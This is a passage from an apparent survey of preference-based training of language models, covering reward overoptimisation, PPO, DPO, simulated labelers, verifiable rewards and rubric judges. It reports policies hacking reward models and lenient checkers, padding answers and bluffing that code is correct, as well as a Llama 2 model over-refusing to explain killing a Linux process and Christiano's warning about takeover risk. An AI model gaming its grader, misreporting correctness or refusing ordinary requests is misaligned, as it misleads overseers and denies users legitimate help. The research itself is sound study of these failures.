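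Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could trust a frozen reward model. They trained several policies against it, each with a different limit on how far it could move from its starting point, and had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. In the most heavily trained policies, the model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgments. Frozen reward models had failed in a similar way on Atari in 2018, but there the game's score revealed the problem, whereas detecting it in summaries required paid human labelers.

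ROUGE, a standard formula for scoring summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used a learned reward model.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT follows

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything that customers asked of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. About 40 contractors wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate, and ranked the model's own answers to 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. Labelers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175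 billion, and they preferred the full-sized version to GPT-3 85% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model was trained to follow the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and the researchers, and they did not claim that it represented human values in general. They described several groups that influenced the outcome. The labelers were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled edge cases. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and what they wanted could conflict with the interests of their own users, for example if they wanted to maximize the time people spent on a platform. The customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's employees. Ouyang and colleagues said they were not claiming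 that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

Researchers instructed InstructGPT's labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning answers that admitted uncertainty. They suspected this was partly why the model hedged too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say.

In 2018, Leike and his co-authors set aside the question of whose preferences an AI should follow. The InstructGPT team, which Leike helped lead, stated the question openly but did not change the training to address it. A single reward model still learned from all the labelers' rankings and gave each answer one score, even when labelers disagreed.

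### Part by part

The table compares the method of 2017 with that of InstructGPT.

| Part | Robots and Atari, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit compared | Two clips of one to two seconds | Four to nine whole answers, ranked | Changed |
| Formula for choices | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry | Kept |
| Allowance for careless answers | One answer in ten is random | None | Dropped |
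| Reward | For each step | One score for a whole answer | Changed |
| Source of states or prompts | The policy's own behaviour | Mostly customers' prompts | Changed |
| Starting policy | Random | Language model that had imitated good answers | Changed |
| Online feedback | Labels throughout training | Batches, mostly on answers from models trained by imitation | Dropped |
| Ensemble of reward models | Usually three, averaged | A single model | Dropped |
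| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | None | Applied at every token | Changed (added) |
| Optimiser | TRPO for robots, A2C for Atari | PPO, a successor of TRPO | Kept in kind |
| Final test | The true reward, or videos where there was none | Labelers' preferences on new customers' prompts | Changed |

Developers did not copy the whole set-up, and some of what they dropped had not proved useful. In 2017, for example, the ensemble of reward models was also used to choose which clips to show, by picking pairs on which the models disagreed. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks this worked worse than picking at random. Developers kept the Bradley-Terry formula almost unchanged, as one would expect if the theory of choice were the most fundamental part of the method.

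The final test changed most, because labelers' preferences replaced a true reward that was independent of how well labelers did their job. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had called it "perilous" to let the same pool of labelers train a model and grade it, since such a test shows only that the model has learned to please them. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this concern by adding labelers who had produced no training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the others did, but they came from the same suppliers, so the test would not have revealed a bias common to all such workers.

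The drift penalty is the main addition, and it did not come from robotics. Ziegler and colleagues took it from Natasha Jaques and others, who had used it to train sequence generators, including dialogue systems. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ for the policy in training and $\pi_0$ for the starting model. The policy then receives

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

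where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.05 in their main runs. If training has made an answer 1,000 times more likely than it was at the start, the penalty is 0.05 × log 1,000, or about 0.35. To be worth it, the answer has to score at least 0.35 more than one whose probability has not changed, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that labelers should prefer it about 59% of the time.

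A penalty like this would have made no sense in 2017, because a walker that starts out thrashing has no behavior worth preserving. A language model can already write, and the penalty keeps its text fluent and close to the kind of answer that labelers have judged, where the reward model is most reliable. Leike and his co-authors had warned in 2018 that a policy would exploit errors in its reward model, so the penalty fits Christiano's account of known weaknesses and later repairs.

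### An optimiser built for robots

Both branches of the 2017 work used policy-gradient algorithms as optimisers. These algorithms run the policy, find out which actions brought more reward than expected, and make those actions more likely. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), on simulated walking and running, notes that the estimates behind these updates can be very noisy and that results can depend heavily on an algorithm's settings. A bad update can turn a robot that nearly walks into one that falls over at once. Since the policy generates its own training data, it then has little except falls to learn from.

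*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced TRPO, which keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Its experiments included simulated robots in MuJoCo, which are hard to control because they have many moving parts, not all of them directly powered, and jolt whenever they touch the ground. Two years later, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, presented PPO, which is simpler and can learn several times from the same batch of experience. They tested it on simulated locomotion and Atari games. In its usual form, PPO maximises

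$$\min\big(f A,\; \text{clip}(f,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big), \qquad f = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $A$, the advantage, is how much better action $a$ turned out than expected in situation $s$. If ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose a good action 10% of the time, raising this to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing in that round. A second neural network, the value network, estimates the expected outcome used to calculate $A$. It helps with long episodes, where a walker's reward depends on hundreds of steps and the algorithm must determine which ones mattered.

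Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradients because they cope with a changing reward model. Ziegler and colleagues took PPO, a policy-gradient method, from OpenAI's public library of reinforcement learning code and left most of its settings at their defaults. Two of PPO's creators also worked on training language models from human feedback. Radford co-wrote Ziegler and colleagues' paper, and Schulman later worked on InstructGPT. Once OpenAI began collecting human feedback in batches, the reward model stayed fixed while a policy trained, so the reason given in 2017 no longer applied. Of all the parts in the table, the optimiser best fits the inheritance account, which predicts that some parts will be kept after the reason for choosing them has gone.

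Developers still had a reason to use some kind of reinforcement learning. A language model chooses discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply backpropagate the reward model's score through those choices to the policy, as they would backpropagate a loss in ordinary neural-network training. This reason does not favour PPO over simpler algorithms.

### The case for something simpler

One objection is that text need not be treated as a series of moves. A robot has to act one step at a time because the world responds to each action, sometimes unexpectedly. When a language model adds a word, the only change is that the text now includes that word. The reward model scores the text only at the end, so the algorithm has to work out which words affected the score, although a labeler could often have pointed them out directly. If an answer puts Madrid on the Danube, the labeler can mark "Madrid",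 and developers can train the model to make that word less likely there.

Marking individual words would work for local mistakes but is less suited to omissions, because no single word is to blame for a missing point. Stiennon and colleagues found that training on feedback improved summaries most in coverage, meaning how much of the important information they include, so judgments of whole texts seem to provide information that marked words would not.

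In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) kept reinforcement learning but questioned nearly everything PPO adds to it. Their main point is that the language model has already been trained when reinforcement learning begins. At each step it could in principle choose any of tens of thousands of tokens, but its earlier training makes only a few at all likely. Updates are therefore much less erratic than on a robot task, and PPO's safeguards against erratic updates are rarely needed.

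"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) tested PPO's components separately. Clipping affected less than 5% of the terms in each batch, and learning was no worse without it. PPO also has a setting that makes updates steadier but adds a systematic error, and the model earned less reward the more this setting was used. The paper then treated the whole answer as a single action, which made it possible to use REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, without a value network.

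Their preferred version, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), generates several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last scores 4 above the average of the other three, so training makes it more likely. The answer that scored 3 equals the average of the others, so training leaves it as it is. The answers that scored 1 and 2 are below average and become less likely.

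On Reddit summaries, RLOO with four answers per prompt won 78% of comparisons with reference texts, against 68% for PPO. On a dialogue dataset, RLOO won 44% to PPO's 29% with one base model and 64% to 32% with another. The last result probably exaggerates PPO's weakness, because PPO's answers averaged only about 17 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO, which suggests that the run had gone wrong. GPT-4 judged the answers, and Ahmadian and colleagues neither checked its verdicts against people's nor studied what happens when a policy exploits its reward model. The experiments that switched off one part at a time are better evidence than the comparisons between finished models, and they support the claim that PPO's safeguards addressed a problem that language models mostly don't have.

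A more radical proposal had come a year earlier. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got rid of both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the penalised reward $R$ above. For any reward function $r$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

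where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the best policy takes the starting model and boosts each answer according to its reward. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is practically impossible to compute, because it is a sum over every answer the model could give. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out:

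$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\lambda \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_0(A \mid x)} + \lambda \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_0(B \mid x)}\right)}$$

Developers can now fit the policy directly to people's choices, just as they would fit a reward model. Suppose λ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The formula then gives the preferred answer a 53% chance of being chosen. If labelers choose it more often than that, further training raises its probability relative to the other answer's.

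In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. DPO removes much of what came from control research, but the Bradley-Terry formula becomes even more central because DPO is derived from it. DPO also keeps the drift penalty, as part of its own formula. In its basic form, it uses no online feedback, because it trains on a fixed set of comparisons and the model writes no new answers while it learns.

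By 2025 and 2026, researchers were using descendants of all these approaches. Lambert's textbook cites PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO, along with two methods from 2025, DAPO and group sequence policy optimization. These two compare several answers to the same prompt, much as RLOO does, and need no value network, but they keep a form of PPO's clipping. DPO now has a research literature of its own, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still credits it with simpler and more stable training than RLHF. The largest developers publish few such details about their newest models, so the academic literature is an imperfect guide to what they use. But PPO's value network has turned out to be dispensable, and its clipping has lasted longer than the experiments of 2024 suggested it would.

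### What the loss of online feedback cost

Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2017 that labels need to be collected throughout training, but three years later OpenAI stopped doing this. Whether the change did harm depends on which part of the feedback was lost. InstructGPT's policy still produced new answers as it learned, but a frozen reward model scored them instead of labelers. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so its policy doesn't produce new ones during training.

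Language models perform measurably worse when training leaves out new answers. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained language models with the same loss function in two ways. Offline models learned from a fixed set of compared answers. Online models wrote new answers during training, and a preference model picked the winners. The preference model was fitted to the same comparisons, so the online models had no extra human information. At the same distance from the starting model, the online models generally did better on all four datasets, and their best results were higher. The gap was largest for summaries and for a dataset on helpfulness.

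Tang and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the gap. Neither the variety nor the quality of the fixed answers accounted for it, and larger policies did not close it. Offline models were better at telling which of two answers people had preferred, but worse at writing good ones. Offline training improved when the fixed answers resembled what the starting model would have written. The experiments were fairly small and used another model in place of human judges, but they suggest that a model learns best from judgments of its own current answers, even if those judgments contain nothing new.

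Evidence on the loss of new labels is thinner. In Ziegler and colleagues' comparison, online feedback won by roughly two to one for summaries, though the result was noisy, and had no benefit for style. One plausible explanation for the contrast with Pong is that a language model, unlike the Pong agent, starts out competent, and the drift penalty holds it near the answers that people have judged, so light training needs few new labels. Stiennon and colleagues' curve shows that when the penalty is too weak, the policy moves away from those answers and the frozen reward model's scores become misleading. New labels on the policy's latest summaries would probably have corrected some of this, as they did on Atari, but nobody ran that comparison.

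Online feedback could not have prevented the worst failure of the 2019 project, however. The model copied because labelers rewarded copying, and they kept rewarding it throughout training. Giving up online collection helped, since it gave researchers time to find out what their labelers were doing. Developers had kept the assumption that labelers' choices reveal what the researchers want, and in these early projects it did more visible damage than the loss of online feedback. This may not hold for systems that train much longer against the same reward model, because the damage from a frozen reward model grows with training, while a labeler's shortcut affects the labels from the first comparison.

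## What replaced the known reward as a standard of correctness

In the robot and Atari experiments, the true reward could both produce labels and grade the finished agent. Language-model researchers had to replace it in both roles. They got cheap labels from neural networks that imitate human judgment. They used people to grade the finished models when they could afford to, and otherwise relied on test scores that they hoped would track quality. More recently, they have moved much of their training to tasks where a program can check the answer, which restores a known reward for part of what language models do.

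### A reward model that plays the human

Stiennon and colleagues plotted their overoptimisation curve from several policies, and paid labellers to judge each one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted enough measurements to fit a formula, which would have taken far more labels than they could buy. They instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

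They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log-ratio in the drift penalty. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score followed

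$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β take different values in the two formulas. α governs the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond that point the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

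If a proxy were just the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimisation would raise the gold score more slowly than the proxy score but would never lower it. If the gold score and the noise had equal variance, for example, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline in the gold score to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy keeps rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

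Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so optimizing against them hurt the gold score less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. The drift penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the value of online feedback. If developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and fit a new reward model before each, the final gold score should rise by $\beta d \log k$. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. They did not test this estimate, but it agrees with the Atari finding that fresh labels limit the damage from a reward model's errors.

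Like the scripted teacher of 2017, the gold model applies a fixed standard consistently, and it both labels the training comparisons and grades the trained policy. But the task's designers wrote the walker's reward formula, whereas the gold model is a fallible network fitted to people's rankings. It can therefore score almost any answer to almost any prompt, which no hand-written formula could do, though any mistake it learned from the labelers is treated as correct.

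Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that they measured the gap between a reward model and its labels but could not measure the gap between the labels and what people want. Their example is a robot hand from the 2017 research that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The 2019 summaries would have caused the same problem, because a gold model fitted to those labelers' choices would have scored copied sentences highly, and the result would have counted as a success. They also note that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to apply to people, and that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

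Other researchers have kept the design. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and finds that performance grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

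where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K is the larger of the two, further optimisation brings nothing without more data, and because of the logarithm the amount of data needed grows very fast. The abstract describes this as a "real-world annotation setup", although a model supplies all the labels.

### Language models that play labelers and users

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated the labelers directly in *AlpacaFarm* and compared their project to the simulators roboticists use for cheap experiments. They created 13 artificial labelers by prompting several of OpenAI's language models in different ways, and randomly reversed a quarter of the answers. A thousand comparisons cost $6, about a fiftieth of what crowd workers charged.

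Dubois and colleagues tested the simulation by running the same training methods twice, once with simulated labels and grading and once with people doing both. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order. This figure somewhat overstates how well the simulation works, because the ranking included models such as GPT-4 and an untuned LLaMA, which nobody would expect to swap places. Among only the models they had trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94. Their main results also include human scores for only four methods that learn from comparisons, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

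A stand-in for human labelers can agree with people and still mislead researchers. A single GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of three human labelers 65% of the time, about as often as another human labeler did (66%). Yet models trained on the GPT-4 labels showed no overoptimisation, and picking the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than PPO. With human labels, quality rose and then fell, and PPO did better. The 13 noisy labelers reproduced the human pattern. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which leaves more errors to exploit. Randomly reversing labels seemed to bring back some of the effect on its own, which suggests that random error can reproduce at least this consequence of human judgment.

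In the robot studies, the benchmark's own formula graded both the agents trained by people and those trained by scripts. Dubois and colleagues also had people judge models trained on human and simulated labels, comparing each with the same reference model. PPO trained on human labels won 55% of the time. It won 50% when trained on the single GPT-4 judge and 43% when trained on the 13 noisy labelers, about the same as the 44% for the model before PPO. The noisy labelers were the most realistic simulation, but training on them produced the weakest model. They are useful for choosing a method, which developers should then apply with better labels.

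The simulated labelers shared at least one weakness with the crowd workers, a preference for longer answers. When the software picked the best of 16 answers, the average length grew from 278 characters to 570. Simulated grading cannot expose a weakness that the simulated labelers share with people. Dubois and colleagues also assume access to a judge much stronger than the model being trained, which a developer of the strongest model does not have.

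Later work gives each simulated person an individual character. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to adapt to a user after seeing a few of that user's choices. They wrote 1,500 profiles of imaginary people who differed in age, gender and location, and had a language model choose between answers as each person would. They treated each user as a different simulated environment, an idea they took from robotics, where engineers vary the friction or lighting of a simulation so that a robot trained in it can cope with the real world.

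A short profile leaves many preferences unstated. If it does not mention food, the language model may favour vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. Singh and colleagues treated this as a defect, so when a profile did not settle a choice, they had the language model pick an answer at random and add a reason for it to the profile. They also discarded comparisons whose outcome changed when the two answers swapped places. The resulting simulated users have a settled opinion on nearly everything, much like the scripted teacher and unlike a real person, who might enjoy both the cake and the steakhouse.

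The trained model beat an unpersonalised one in 83% of comparisons judged by simulated users and 68% of those judged by 50 real people, who answered 11 questions each. Personalisation clearly still helped with real users, but less than with simulated ones. The 15-point gap is not an exact measure of the simulation's error, because the questions differed as well as the users.

In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) stay even closer to the original scripted teacher. Their assistant chooses, for example, which drink to bring with a sandwich. In the main experiments, a program that knows the right choice accepts or corrects each decision. They also test the system with 30 people in a separate study.

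| Stand-in for people | Source of its preferences | Treatment of errors | Check against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted teacher, 2017 | Formula written for the task | Makes none | Human labels on the same tasks |
| Gold reward model, 2022 | Network fitted to human rankings | Makes none, by definition | None |
| AlpacaFarm, 2023 | 13 prompted language models | A quarter of answers reversed | People label and grade the same methods |
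| FSPO, 2025 | Language model with a written profile | Inconsistent comparisons removed | 50 people judge the finished model |

### Whether a good reward model makes a good policy

Developers who train on real human labels need a quick way to judge a reward model. They usually hold back some comparisons and count how often the model gives the labeler's preferred answer the higher score. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, argue that this agreement rate may have little to do with the quality of the final policy. Developers fit the reward model to one set of data, train the policy to maximise its score, and evaluate the result with other tests, and nothing in the mathematics links these three steps. Lambert and Calandra call this "objective mismatch".

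The term "objective mismatch" comes from control research. A robot can learn to predict how its body will move and use those predictions to plan, but the most accurate predictor does not always produce the best walking. In control, the environment supplies a true reward, so researchers can measure how much the mismatch hurts performance. Lambert and Calandra point out that many remedies from control do not transfer directly to RLHF because it has no such reward. They illustrate the problem with a version of Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Theirs is a position paper without experiments, but later studies have tested for the mismatch in RLHF.

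The most detailed replacement for the known reward is in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good answer and three bad ones, so a reward model that guesses scores 25%. The researchers chose questions with a right answer because they consider people's preferences too subjective a target. A program checks whether answers follow instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". For factual questions, two language models have to agree on whether an answer is accurate. For mathematics, the researchers took a majority vote among answers and then checked each item by hand. A small group of questions has several right answers, such as the colours of the rainbow, and tests whether a reward model arbitrarily scores some of them higher than others.

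Malik and colleagues then had 113 of the reward models pick the best of 16 answers, and benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87. The scores were much less informative for training with PPO. The starting model averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests, and DPO raised that to 60.3. Of 17 reward models used with PPO, the weakest produced worse policies, but decent ones, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all produced policies about as good as the DPO model. Some high-scoring reward models hardly helped because they had started from a different language model than the policy.

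A likely reason for the contrast is that best-of-n sampling only chooses among answers the starting model already writes. PPO moves the policy towards new answers, where a reward model's particular weaknesses matter more. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is a prerequisite for successful RLHF but does not guarantee it.

Other results are less favourable to the benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model led the policy to write longer answers, while answer length stayed stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. In that work, a reward model's susceptibility to this kind of exploitation mattered more than its RewardBench score.

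*R-Align* (2026) suggests a better predictor for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Their accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the policies they trained performed, but a score that also counted the quality of their reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with the policies' results on one benchmark. A reward model that prefers the right answer because it is longer passes an accuracy test but trains the policy to pad its answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see the same weakness in bare preferences.

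### Answers a program can check

For some tasks, developers do not need a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of, for example, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program can compare the last line of a solution with the known result, run code against unit tests, or pass a proof to a proof checker. The Allen Institute for AI named the method in 2024 and used it to train its Tülu 3 models on mathematics and on instructions with checkable constraints. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, made the method famous in January 2025. Its developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found such models vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

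Much as in 2017, one rule can both train the policy and grade it, and reward hacking can be measured again. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out that most studies infer hacking from later tests or anecdotes because they have no true reward for individual answers. Its experiments use tasks whose rules exist as executable code, so an exact checker can score every answer. The researchers built seven faulty checkers, each with an error at one stage of the reward calculation, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each one while separately scoring its answers with the exact checker.

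In every repeated run, training against one overly generous checker led to lower true reward than training against the exact one, and in most runs the difference was statistically significant. A second generous checker led to an even larger loss of true reward. The paper acknowledges that exact checkers are less widely applicable, since few tasks come with complete rules in code.

A checker can also verify one part of an answer exactly and leave another unchecked. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward given to a model for stating that a program is correct, whether or not it is. The model can instead look for an input on which the program fails, which software checks by running the program. A model that seldom finds such inputs can get more reward by always declaring the program correct, so training may teach it to bluff. The checks all work as intended, and the fault lies in rewarding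 a claim that nobody checks.

### Rubrics for everything else

Medical advice, a film script or a reply to a worried friend has no answer key. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such tasks as having several requirements at once and many acceptable answers. Developers increasingly train models on these tasks with rubrics, which list explicit criteria for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and 2 for avoiding a dangerous dose. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 out of 10.

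A rubric makes visible the standard that a reward model hides in its parameters, but a judge still has to apply the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with either a weak or a strong judge and had three leading language models recheck its answers. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

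The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right general topic. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The rubrics themselves were a second problem, which a better judge did not solve. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer could meet by including particular content. The policy learned to write longer answers packed with claims, and scores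 for factual correctness and relevance fell. It could also satisfy safety criteria with a stock sentence about consulting a doctor.

Language models judged both comparisons, so the disagreement does not alone prove that the trained policy was worse. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their examiners as a stronger reference, not as the truth, although the examiners agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. Dubois and colleagues found a general bias toward long answers in earlier judges, but that bias would have favoured the trained policy, so it cannot explain why judges without a rubric preferred the original.

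Tian and colleagues try to keep rubrics useful by changing them during training. When every current answer meets a criterion, it no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones, so the software replaces it with one aimed at a remaining flaw. This applies online feedback to the standard itself. For video scripts, it raised quality by 3.8 points out of 100 compared with fixed rubrics. The same language model, GPT-5.4, wrote the new criteria and graded the finished scripts, a double role like the scripted teacher's. However, people who compared scripts without knowing which method produced them also favoured the new method.

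Researchers who study rubrics have also brought back the gold model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each policy with the training judge and a stronger "gold" judge, and treats a widening gap between their scores as the sign of hacking. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge cannot create or hide such a gap. This is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every score. But if both judges overrate long answers and the answers keep getting longer, the two scores can rise together while quality falls.

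At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported that month in "'Sock puppets'". The concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The experiments with faulty checkers and weak judges support the claim about gaming, at least for small models, but their design cannot show whether a model that exploits its grader would also try to take power. The warning extends Christiano's earlier doubts about simple methods to systems that he now considers close.

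### Do the methods choose the problems?

Researchers may favour problems with checkable answers because their methods need them, and this history offers considerable evidence for that. The designers of the robot benchmarks set aside tasks that no agent could solve. Malik and colleagues left subjective preferences out of their benchmark, and verifiable rewards first spread in mathematics and code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes a "reliability cliff" where rewards stop being mechanically checkable and agreement with the truth drops sharply. Developers who want steady progress have an obvious reason to work on tasks where rewards can still be checked. But mathematics and code are also valuable in themselves, so their popularity does not prove that researchers chose them to suit their methods.

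Researchers can reply that no method can be validated without some cases where the answer is known. Ibarz and colleagues recognised reward hacking because Atari games keep score, and Gao and colleagues could draw their curves only after treating one model's scores as correct. Without such a reference, researchers cannot tell from a rising reward whether the policy is improving or exploiting flaws in the reward. This is a convincing reason to use checkable tasks as test cases, but it does not show that they fairly represent what people want from language models, or which findings carry over.

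Findings about a checker's mistakes seem to carry over fairly well from checkable tasks, since weak judges of medical answers and faulty checkers of coded rules led to the same kind of exploitation. Incomplete standards are harder to study with checkable tasks because, in a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, the right number is most of what anyone wants. A list of facts that medical advice should contain leaves out much of what people want from the advice, so even a perfect judge of that list would reward a bloated answer.

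*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise by deliberately giving the judge a known bias and observing when the policy begins to exploit it. This works on open-ended tasks because the researchers need to know only one of the judge's errors, not the right answer to every prompt. The method can show how quickly a policy finds a weakness and whether a monitor detects it, but only for weaknesses that researchers think to plant.

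## Modelling labelers as noisy but rational judges

Experimenters who build a bias into an artificial judge know what errors it makes. Nobody knows this about human labelers, so developers rely on the Bradley-Terry formula to describe how people judge. As robotics researchers use it, the formula combines three claims: people judge a clip by adding up the rewards within it, their errors are random, and one reward function fits everyone. Any of these claims can be false while the others hold, and the consequences for training depend on which one is false.

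### Judging totals or judging decisions

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people do not judge a clip by its partial return, the total reward within it. Suppose two walkers each start ten steps from a goal and lose 1 point per step until they reach it. One takes two steps toward the goal and the other two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard formula predicts that labelers will choose each clip half the time. Most people would presumably pick the walker that is getting closer, because they can see that the other now has further to go.

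Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward an agent could still collect from a given position. Both walkers start at −10. The one that approached the goal has lost 2 points and will lose 8 more, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. The other has lost 2 and will lose 12 more, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. If the Bradley-Terry formula uses negative regret in place of partial return, labelers should choose the first clip with probability $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98%.

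When chance affects the outcome, regret depends on the decision, not on the result. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it was still a poor decision. The 2017 instructions had steered contractors toward judging by partial return instead.

To find out how people judge without such instructions, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. The player loses 1 or 2 points per move, depending on the road surface, and 50 for hitting a sheep. A coin adds a point, a roadblock subtracts one, and reaching the destination adds 50. After practice rounds, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

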